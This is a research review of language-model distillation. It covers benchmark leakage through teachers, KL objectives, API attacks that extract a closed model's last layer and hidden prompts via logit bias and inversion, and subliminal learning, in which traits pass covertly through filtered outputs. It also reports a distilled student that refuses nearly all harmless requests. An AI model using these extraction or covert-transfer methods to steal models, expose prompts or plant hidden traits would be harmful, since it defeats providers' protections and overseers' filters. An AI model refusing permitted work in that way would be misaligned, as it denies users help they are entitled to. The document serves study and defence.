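The same kind of leak could inflate test scores. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, then distilled it into a student using medical exam questions. The student, a two-layer version of the language model BERT, scored 73.9% on GPQA, compared with 25.8% without the contaminated teacher. A few of the medical questions resembled GPQA questions, but a student distilled on English reading-comprehension questions, which had almost no overlap with GPQA, still scored 69.2%. The effect was much smaller in larger, more modern models. A Llama student with 3 billion weights reached 39.4% after distillation on the medical questions.

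In *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect on eight classification benchmarks and found a statistically significant increase in only two cases. Leakage grew when they made the training data less like the test data. They conclude that distillation usually removes most of the advantage a teacher gains from training on the test data.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, used GPQA again with newer models and added a clean teacher for comparison. After distillation on general instructions, their smallest student scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher with the contaminated teacher than with the clean one, a difference of eight to ten of the test's 198 questions. The gain was about as large when the student trained on the teacher's written answers as when it trained on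 the full probabilities, so in this case the leak did not depend on soft targets.

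## Distilling language models from probabilities or from text

A language model predicts one token at a time, so a text of 1,000 tokens gives a student 1,000 classification problems, each with tens of thousands of possible answers. A teacher can supply a soft target for each problem. But these targets take a great deal of storage, and companies that sell access to their models often return little more than text. Much of the research on distilling language models is therefore about how much of the teacher's output a student can do without.

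### Soft targets for words and for sentences

The simplest method applies ordinary distillation at every position. The teacher and student read the same text, and the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token:

$$L = -\sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \log q_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ and $q_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and student give to token $v$ at position $t$, given the text before it.

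Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, pointed out that a translator has to get whole sentences right, not just the next word. A teacher gives every complete translation a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its words. There are far too many possible translations for a student to match them all, so Kim and Rush used one translation of each sentence, found with beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once and keeps the best. The student then trained on these translations as if people had written them. Using only one translation discards everything about the teacher's second and third choices. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) describes this method as distillation over whole sentences with a temperature close to zero.

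The table gives their results in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. "Greedy" means the model picks the most probable word at each step.

| Training | English–German, greedy | English–German, beam | Thai–English, greedy | Thai–English, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Student, plus word-level soft targets | 15.4 | 17.7 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
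| Student, teacher's translations | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 13.4 |
| Student, teacher's translations and soft targets | 18.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 14.3 | 15.7 |

For German, the teacher's text was much more useful than its word-level probabilities. Kim and Rush suggest that a small student does better if it learns the teacher's most probable translations instead of using its capacity on all the possible ones. The German student assigned its greedy translation an average of 0.9% of the total probability before distillation and 16.9% after training on the teacher's text. Its translations improved, but its perplexity on human translations (roughly, the number of words it is choosing between) rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so its estimates of how probable other translations were had become worse. For Thai, adding the soft targets to the teacher's text improved the results further.

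### Forward and reverse KL divergence

A student that can't match its teacher exactly has to make some errors, and the loss determines which ones. The forward KL divergence, which ordinary distillation minimises, weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL divergence weights it by the student's:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

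Suppose a teacher model continues "She poured herself a cup of", and a small student model can learn only one of two imperfect versions of the teacher's probabilities.

| | Tea | Coffee | Gravel | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.4999 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.34 |
| Student B | 0.98 | 0.0199 | 0.0001 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

The forward divergence favours student A, which covers both drinks but writes "gravel" one time in five. The reverse divergence favours student B, which almost never writes nonsense but also hardly ever writes "coffee". Researchers call student A's behaviour mode-covering and student B's mode-seeking.

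The two losses also differ in how quickly a student can learn something new, as Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, showed. The forward gradient for a token's logit is $q - p$. If the teacher gives a token 0.9 and the student gives it one in a million, the gradient is about −0.9, a strong push upwards. The reverse gradient is

$$q(v)\left[\log \frac{q(v)}{p(v)} - \text{reverse KL}\right]$$

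The factor $q(v)$ makes the reverse gradient tiny for a token the student neglects. If the student puts nearly all its probability on a token to which the teacher gives 0.1, the reverse gradient for the neglected token is about −0.000016, over 50,000 times weaker than the forward gradient, so the student gets almost no correction even though it is badly wrong.

The choice between forward and reverse divergence should matter most for a student trained from scratch, and Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) found a large effect for such students in *Sparse Logit Sampling*. They trained small language models on web text, with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model as the teacher. The loss on real text was 2.81 without distillation, 2.75 with the forward divergence and 3.37 with the reverse, so the reverse divergence was much worse than having no teacher.

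### Learning from the student's own text

A student that trains only on text it didn't write never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an arithmetic mistake in the second line of a solution, it has to continue from text that its teacher would probably never have written. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. The teacher then gives its own probabilities at each position in that text, and training usually minimises the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's.

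The method is now common in the later stages of training, after a model has learned to predict ordinary text. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers used it. They describe three versions, which need different amounts of information from the teacher:

- The full version compares all the probabilities at each position.
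- The top-K version compares only the K tokens that the student considers most probable. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses 16.
- The sampled-token version looks only at the token the student wrote, and rewards it by $\log p - \log q$.

The average of $\log q - \log p$ over many samples equals the reverse divergence, so the sampled-token version is correct on average. But it is noisy, and *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) warns that it can make a student's answers less diverse. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) compares it with the full version, using one model as both teacher and student. The full version uses tens of thousands of times as many numbers and gave modestly higher scores, 84.1 and 60.0 against 82.1 and 57.3 for sampled tokens.

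Li and colleagues' measurements suggest why so few numbers are enough. In successful runs, the overlap between the student's and teacher's top-K lists rose from 72% to 91%, and the shared tokens held 97–99% of the probability. Training on those tokens alone worked as well as training on the whole top-K list. The reverse divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the student assigns low probability, so leaving them out changes little. In this setting, much of the useful signal is in the relative probabilities of a few plausible tokens rather than in the one-in-a-billion probabilities that Hinton emphasised.

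The same weighting limits what a student can learn. Strauss and colleagues used on-policy distillation to teach a student to write code with software libraries published after the student's release. Training with the forward divergence worked, but training with the reverse divergence taught the student little of the new knowledge. When the student was already fairly competent, the reverse divergence worked as well or better, especially if the teacher was much more capable.

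A higher-scoring teacher doesn't guarantee a better student either. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-weight model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) and distilled two teachers into it. One was the same model before that training, and the other was a 7-billion-weight relative that scored slightly higher than the student. With both teachers, the student fell back to roughly its level before reinforcement learning. It had picked up the teachers' way of working through a problem, which gave good scores at the 7-billion-weight teacher's size but not at the student's. When the student's and teacher's ways of reasoning differed too much for on-policy distillation to work, training the student on the teacher's written solutions first helped.

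Strauss and colleagues also compared two training methods, one that matches the teacher at each token separately and one that minimises the divergence over whole answers. In the whole-answer version, a student can lower its loss by choosing an opening after which it and the teacher agree, even one the teacher would rarely choose. A small Qwen3 student trained this way refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Presumably the two models agreed closely on how a refusal continues once begun. Matching token by token avoided the problem.

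### Keeping only some of the probabilities

On-policy distillation requires running the teacher throughout training. For a fixed collection of text, running the teacher once and reusing its saved probabilities for many students takes less computation. With Llama 3's vocabulary, however, saving every probability for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes, even at one byte per number.

An obvious way to save space is to store only the teacher's K largest probabilities. Anshumann and colleagues showed that this teaches the student the wrong distribution. If $p$ is the teacher's probability for a saved token, $q$ is the student's, and $S$ is the sum of the K saved probabilities, the gradient for that token changes from $q - p$ to $Sq - p$, which is zero when $q = p/S$. If the saved probabilities add up to 0.8, the student learns to give a token 0.5 where the teacher gave it 0.4, and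 to give the discarded tokens zero probability. *Let the Data Decide* applies the cut before the softmax, which scales up the remaining probabilities in the same way.

Their alternative is to draw tokens at random from the teacher's probabilities and save how often each one comes up. With 50 draws at each position, a token with a probability of 0.0001 appears in only about one target in 200, but it gets a weight of 0.02 when it does, so its average weight is correct. The table shows the results for students with 300 million weights and a teacher with 3 billion. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy. The last column compares the direction each kind of target moves the student's weights with the direction full probabilities move them.

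| Target | Loss on real text | Calibration error | Angle from full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token, no teacher | 2.81 | 0.4% or 1.2% | not measured |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% | 58° |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% | 48° |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% | 30° |
| About 12 tokens, drawn at random | 2.75 | 0.8% | 4° |
| All probabilities | 2.75 | 0.7% | 0° |

(The paper gives two different calibration errors for the student without a teacher.)

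A student trained on twelve randomly drawn tokens did as well as one trained on the whole vocabulary, while one trained on the twelve most probable tokens did worse than one trained without a teacher. Even an average of 2.4 different tokens per position reduced the loss to 2.77. So the student needs some information about improbable tokens, but not all of it at every position, because it can average over many positions.

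Top-K fails partly because of the scaling and partly because of the missing tokens. Anshumann and colleagues tried saving 50 probabilities and giving the remaining probability to one extra "ghost" token, which corrects the scaling. This lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77, still above 2.75. Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other tokens gave a loss of 2.85. Giving it to the actual next token worked best, with a loss of 2.76.

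Loss on real text can exaggerate the damage from truncation. Among students with 3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the top-12 student had a loss of 2.50, compared with 2.37 for a student without a teacher, but it scored higher on a set of standard tests, 56.6 to 55.6. Students trained with full probabilities and with random sampling both scored 57.5. Truncation evidently harmed the student's probabilities more than its ability to choose the right answer.

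### What sampled text leaves out

Text that a teacher writes is also a random sample from its probabilities, but with only one draw at each position. If the teacher samples without altering its probabilities, the gradient from its text is correct on average, and a student with unlimited text would eventually learn the same distribution. The difficulty is the amount of text. With $n$ draws from the same context, the typical relative error in estimating a probability $p$ is

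$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}$$

Estimating a token's probability to within 10% takes about 100 draws if the probability is 0.5 and about a million if it is 1 in 10,000, with every draw following exactly the same text. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens before sampling, so their probabilities can't be estimated from any amount of sampled text.

A student can partly make up for this by combining evidence from similar contexts, as it does in ordinary training. This works for anything the teacher does often. For example, Kim, Kotha and colleagues' student kept most of an ensemble's improvement without soft targets. It works much less well for knowledge that affects only small probabilities. In *Beyond Owls*, for instance, training on sampled text did not pass on the numerical task.

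Text can also include the steps leading to an answer, which are missing from a soft target for the answer alone, such as a full set of probabilities for the four letters of a multiple-choice question. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer, may run to thousands of tokens. It puts into words intermediate results that the teacher might otherwise have computed only in its activations, and it gives the student a target for each step. The student can then learn to break a problem into parts without having to discover the parts from the final answer. Li and colleagues' preliminary training on written solutions worked this way, using only the teacher's text to bring the student's reasoning closer to the teacher's.

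### What probabilities disclose about a closed model

Companies that keep a model's weights secret let customers query it through an application programming interface (API). Some APIs have returned probabilities along with the text, and customers could use these probabilities to infer facts about the model.

The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of $h$ activations by a matrix $W$ to produce a logit for each of $l$ tokens. Typically $h$ is a few thousand and $l$ is about 32,000 to 130,000. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same $h$ columns of $W$. If $h$ were 2, any third list of logits would be a weighted sum of the first two, however long the lists were. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to find $h$. They sent a model more than $h$ random prompts and counted how many of the resulting lists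 were linearly independent.

The method was almost exact on open models, where the answer could be checked. It estimated 2,047 for a model with 2,048 activations. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it estimated 757 where the design has 768, and further analysis suggested that the model uses only 757 dimensions. The same data can also be used to recover $W$, apart from a change of coordinates that can't be detected from the outputs.

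Commercial APIs didn't return all the logits. OpenAI's returned probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to raise tokens into the top few, read their probabilities and subtracted the bias, repeating this until they could reconstruct the full list. For under $20, they extracted the whole last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that its width $h$ was 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. Finding $h$ for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo cost under $200, and they estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. The last layer is a small part of any model, but its width is a good clue to the model's total size, which OpenAI had not published. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explores how the same data might reveal something about the layer before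 the last.

Probabilities can also reveal a prompt. Companies often place hidden instructions before a customer's message, and these instructions change the probabilities of thousands of tokens. A hidden instruction about cooking, for example, might make "oven" a thousand times more probable but still far too improbable to appear. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) describes a second model that learned to reconstruct prompts from next-token probabilities. This second model recovered 27% of prompts exactly from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Nazir and Finlayson (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, used the probabilities from several successive tokens. Because each list of logits has only $h$ independent numbers, they could compress the lists without losing information. Their method's exact recovery rate was two to three and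 a half times that of earlier methods, and in one case it was 60% compared with 17%.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Restricting access to probabilities also rules out the usual forms of on-policy distillation, which need at least one teacher probability for each token the student writes, but a customer can still train a student on the teacher's text. Some risk to hidden prompts also remains, because the text depends on them too. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) studies how to recover prompts from text alone, though it assumes the attacker has the model's weights.

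### The dispute over copying closed models

This last possibility became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. The most detailed accusation came in September, when three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from American models, including reasoning traces, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. Anthropic attributes over 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP, an American policy organisation that collected these figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, cautions that nobody has independently verified them. China's foreign ministry called the accusations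 unfounded, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers had already objected in July to a lack of evidence about that model. A Reuters review did find Chinese developers training smaller systems on American models' output, but left the scale and effect uncertain, according to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026).

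The lack of logits is a weak reason to dismiss the accusations. Kim and Rush's student learned more from its teacher's text than from its probabilities, and reasoning traces are well suited to teaching a capable model how to solve problems, write code or use tools. But Anshumann and colleagues used 100 billion tokens to train a student of only 3 billion weights, so a few billion tokens of copied text could not replace a large model's initial training. The agencies' claim that distillation was the core of these companies' work therefore needs more support than the volume of text they cite. Their chronology is also loose, since they date R1's release to early 2025 but list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for R1 and V3. Those two models came out later that year and could have contributed only to updated versions. Copying probably helped some Chinese models, but the public evidence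 doesn't show how much. The agencies advise American companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, since a company can withhold its probabilities but must give its customers some text.

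## How traits pass through unrelated outputs

A language model with a preference for cats can pass it to another model through lists of numbers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning, and later studies mostly follow their method. Researchers give the first model, called the teacher, a system prompt (instructions that precede a conversation) saying that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences such as "192, 437, 362". They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. Then they train a fresh copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on the remaining answers and ask this copy for its favourite animal.

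Li, Ying and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The student of the teacher that preferred cats chose them in 91.1% of its answers, compared with 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for a student whose teacher had no preference.

The effect is inconsistent. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a teacher passed on a prompted preference to a meaningful degree in only one of four models tested. When the preference does transfer, it must have changed the teacher's probabilities for numbers, because the student has nothing else to learn from, although a person reading the numbers would see no sign of it.

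### Learning digits from outputs that stand for nothing

A much smaller experiment makes the effect easier to understand. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used a network with two hidden layers and 13 logits, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. They trained the teacher on labelled digits, using only the ten digit logits. The three extra logits also changed, because the network computes them from the same hidden layers.

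The student started with the same random weights as the teacher. It learned only to match the teacher's three extra logits on images of random noise, so its training included no digits, labels or digit logits. Over 100 repetitions, its average accuracy on real digits was 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual students scored between 26% and 76%. Unlike Hinton's student, which had never seen a 3 but received a probability for 3 with every image, these students received no outputs that stood for a digit.

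Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a single hidden layer and got 75.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 9.5% when the student started with different random weights from the teacher's. Training only the student's hidden layer gave 73.1%, while training only the weights leading to the extra logits gave 8.4%, the same as no training. The student's knowledge of digits must therefore be in the hidden layer. Its digit logits still use their random starting weights, but the teacher started with the same weights, so the teacher's hidden layer learned to give correct answers through very similar ones.

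### Why a shared start makes this work

Suppose a network has one shared weight, $w$. For an input $x$, its digit logit is $2wx$ and its extra output is $-3wx$. The teacher and student both start with a weight of 1, and the teacher's training raises its weight to 1.1. For an input of 1, this lowers the teacher's extra output from −3 to −3.3. The student's extra output is still −3, and training can lower it towards the teacher's only by raising $w$. This also raises the student's digit logit from 2 towards 2.2, as the teacher's training did.

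If both networks had a factor of +3 instead of −3, the student would again raise $w$. But if the teacher had −3 and the student +3, training would move the student's output from 3 towards −3.3 by lowering $w$, which would move its digit logit the wrong way.

Li and colleagues derive the general version for a teacher and student that each take one small training step from the same weights, $\theta_0$. Let $J_z(x)$ be the matrix of rates at which the digit logits for input $x$ change with each weight, and $J_h(x)$ the same for the extra outputs. The teacher takes a step of size $\eta_T$ on a labelled digit $x$:

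$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = -\eta_T\, J_z(x)^\top r$$

Here $r$ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit logits, which is its probabilities minus the hard target. The student then takes a step of size $\eta_S$ to reduce the squared difference between its extra outputs and the teacher's on a noise image $u$. For small changes, that difference is $J_h(u)(\theta_0 - \theta_T)$, so the student's step is

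$$\theta_S - \theta_0 \approx \eta_S\, J_h(u)^\top J_h(u)\,(\theta_T - \theta_0)$$

Multiplying by $J_z(x)$ gives the change in the student's digit logits. Substituting the teacher's step then gives

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta_S\,\eta_T\, M M^\top r, \qquad M = J_z(x)\, J_h(u)^\top$$

The matrix $MM^\top$ is positive semi-definite, so $r^\top M M^\top r$, which equals the squared length of $M^\top r$, is never negative. For small steps, the student's logits therefore can't move in a direction that increases the loss on the digit. In the tiny network, the factor of −3 likewise appears twice, once in the teacher's output and once in the student's correction, so its sign cancels.

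The result can still be zero, and the derivation helps to predict when. If $W_z$ and $W_h$ are the weights that turn the last hidden activations into digit logits and extra outputs, then

$$M M^\top = W_z\, K\, W_h^\top W_h\, K^\top W_z^\top$$

where $K$ measures how much a weight change made for the noise image also changes the hidden activations for the digit. The rank of $W_h^\top W_h$, or the number of independent directions it preserves, is at most the number of extra outputs. More outputs should therefore help, up to a point. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose steeply from one output and levelled off between five and ten. Even without this bottleneck, the student reached only about 83%.

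$K$ also has to be large enough. Li and colleagues argue that random noise is best because it affects the hidden layer in many different ways. Noise did transfer more than real images of digits, while constant images and images with shuffled pixels did even worse than digits or failed. But the formula alone doesn't imply that noise will beat digits, since one might equally expect a weight change made for one digit to have a large effect on another.

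The guarantee covers only the first step, and real training takes hundreds. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, though on average they were almost at right angles to that direction. When they removed this small component from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the extra logits about as well as before. The component was therefore responsible for nearly all the transfer.

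### Steering vectors

A language model computes its probabilities for "cat" and "437" from the same hidden layers, so training on numbers could also change its answers about animals. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations.

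The teacher's vector is the average difference that the cat prompt made to its activations. During training, the student's activations moved in nearly the same direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers prevented almost all the transfer. Adding the vector to a model without a cat prompt made that model write numbers that passed on the preference. Cancelling the student's learned vector removed more than half of the effect.

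On this account, a preference should pass only if its vector can steer the original model. Among 16 animals, those with more effective vectors tended to transfer better. In Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors for rabbits, frogs, giraffes and raccoons failed to steer the model, and preferences for those animals failed to transfer. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, later got preferences for rabbits and frogs to pass strongly in the same model by changing the training settings, so at least two of the four failures to transfer did not depend on the animal alone.

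In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested the idea more directly by freezing the student's weights and training only a steering vector on the numbers. This worked better than ordinary fine-tuning when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector, but failed when it came from a system prompt. They didn't test Blank and colleagues' main model, and they trained only one vector at one layer, so the steering account may still hold in other setups. Blank and colleagues don't claim it explains the whole effect.

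### Accidental connections

Hadley and Gultepe describe two ways a preference could get into the numbers. A cat-loving model might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, which would be a meaningful connection. Or the cat prompt might make some numbers more likely because of a quirk in the weights, which they call non-semantic. On their account, a student with the same weights has the same quirks, so it can recover the preference from the numbers.

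To find out whether meaningful or accidental connections matter more, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights before making the teacher and student from them. Noise should blur meaningful connections but add accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a preference, though they acknowledge that it doesn't prove this happens in the original models.

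They also compare the teacher to a random network, in which prompts about lions and tigers need not produce similar numbers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) provides evidence against this comparison. When a teacher's favourite colour was emerald, for example, the student's probability of answering "green" could grow by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In all 30 settings tested, students' probabilities rose more for answers related to the teacher's preference than for unrelated ones. Teachers with related preferences also tended to shift the probabilities of numbers in similar ways, so similar colours seem to share their connections to particular numbers, even if those connections are arbitrary.

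Their results also give the steering account some support. They took the change in activations that each teacher's prompt caused, added it to the untrained model, and compared the effect on that model's answers with what students later learned. The correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings.

### Whether the effect depends on low-rank training

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices. Their width, called the rank, limits how the model can change. At rank 1, each weight matrix can change in only one direction, while full fine-tuning can change every weight freely.

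In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. They concluded that transfer was a side effect of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and none with plain stochastic gradient descent.

Feng and colleagues showed that the peak at intermediate ranks came from using the same learning rate, or step size, for every rank, when low ranks need larger steps. With the best learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Plain gradient descent worked too, given enough data.

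The number of different sequences mattered more than the amount of training. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 sequences acquired less of the preference than students trained for two passes over 25,800. Penalising large weight changes had a similar effect to adding data. For a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 sequences, the penalty raised the rate of naming cats from 0% to about 80%.

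Feng and colleagues attribute all these results to regularisation. A student with plenty of freedom and little data can fit each sequence separately, but a more restricted student has to fit them all with one simple change, such as becoming more like a cat-loving model. Regularisation therefore strengthens this kind of transfer, although it reduced the copying of memorised text in Borkar and colleagues' experiments.

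Two other studies found the effect without LoRA, so low-rank training isn't necessary, though it can make the effect much stronger when data is limited. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports the effect in the small model Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), fully fine-tuned students of a teacher biased toward cats generated cats more often than the original model did.

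Nief and colleagues' other main finding, that the effect depends on context, still stands. A student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt named wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the original model. For cats and eagles, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. Transfer in practice may also be weaker than in Feng and colleagues' headline results, since they chose the learning rates that produced the most transfer. When they chose the rates by how well the student predicted new number sequences, preferences for owls and dogs hardly passed at any rank.

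### Which numbers carry the preference

At most points in a sequence, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same next number. Simon Schrodi and colleagues call the exceptions divergence tokens, and Nief and colleagues report that leaving them out of training eliminated the effect. This shows where the signal is but not why these tokens would make a student like cats, so it fits both the steering-vector and accidental-connection explanations. If the signal depends on particular numbers at particular points, scrambling the numbers should destroy it. Cloud, Schrodi and their colleagues found that shuffling numbers among a teacher's answers greatly reduced transfer.

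In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Angela Tang, Vishesh Anand and Gonçalo Paulo got a different result with smaller models that had not been trained to follow instructions. They counted how often each number came first in 10,000 of the teacher's answers. Then they took sequences from a model with no preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The new sequences kept neither the teacher's ordering nor any relation to the prompts, but they still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in three versions of Pythia and 5–36% in four versions of OLMo, another open model.

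So in Pythia, much of the preference shows up in how often the teacher uses each number, which is close to what Hinton meant by dark knowledge. In OLMo, and apparently in larger models, more of it depends on the order of the numbers. Divergence tokens alone therefore can't explain the effect in every model.

### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that preferences passed through numbers only when the teacher and student came from the same original model or had the same starting weights. Li and colleagues call shared starting weights a strict requirement, and their digit experiment supports this. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested the requirement in language models by comparing models that differed in starting weights, in the order or content of their initial training data, or in both.

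For each teacher with a favourite animal, they trained students on numbers it generated and control students on numbers from a model without the preference. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The last column gives the typical gain over the matched control, in percentage points, for those students only.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
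|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: different starting weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
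| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was far stronger within the same model, but it appeared in every comparison. When Pythia models differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, a count that would exceed 586 by chance only one time in twenty. But the gains were usually tiny, and the largest ones between Pythia models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at predicting ordinary text.

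Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. They trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

These results contradict the claim that language models need shared starting weights, but they are consistent with Li and colleagues' mathematics, which shows that shared starting weights are sufficient. When digit networks start from different weights, their extra outputs have nothing in common. Two language models, however, use the same numbers and were trained on similar text, so they may have learned some of the same connections between numbers and words. In OLMo, sharing training data helped slightly more than sharing starting weights.

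Tang, Anand and Paulo also tested on-policy distillation, in which the students continued ordinary text. The teachers had learned a preference for bears from invented documents. This preference passed to students more consistently than through numbers, and with less training. It reached the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Teachers from the same model as the student had no consistent advantage.

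But the soft targets were related to the preference. Although the text never mentioned bears, the teacher ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely far more often than the original model did. Removing 43 animal-name tokens from the loss greatly reduced transfer within the same model and almost eliminated it from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Filtering the text does little to prevent transfer if the student is still trained on the teacher's probability for "bear".

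Ordinary prose can pass on a preference too. Feng and colleagues examined a published set of answers that a teacher favouring Catholicism had given to everyday instructions. A filter had already removed the answers that seemed to refer to Catholicism, but about one in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different model, students trained on those answers named Catholicism about half as often. Some apparent cases of subliminal learning may therefore be ordinary learning from faint hints.

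A model's ability to pass on a preference also turned out to be separate from its ability to acquire one. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. Copies saved at step 2,000 of the models' initial training could already pass a preference to later copies, but could hardly acquire one. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that a teacher's outputs are harmless, since another student might learn from them.

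### Skills, rules and facts

Almost any language model can express a preference for cats if asked, so a student might only be strengthening a tendency it already has. *Beyond Owls* uses a numerical task to show that a new skill can pass from teacher to student as well. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network that maps four integers to four others. No model could have been trained on this mapping before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday instructions, and a filter removed all digits and words related to the task.

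A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The best linear formula fitted directly to the teacher's examples accounted for 27%, so the student had learned some of the mapping's nonlinear structure. The student trained only on the text failed the task, but it did learn to answer with four integers, which the original model almost never did.

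A student model that could already count letters, though poorly, improved after training only on text from a teacher that had learned to count them. The text consisted of the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions. The student's accuracy rose from 27% to 60% in the best setting, while students trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

These skills are hard to explain with a single steering vector. The best vector the researchers found for the random network did as well as the student on integers, but accounted for only 11% of the variation on inputs halfway between integers, compared with the student's 29%. For letter counting, the best vector reached 49% accuracy.

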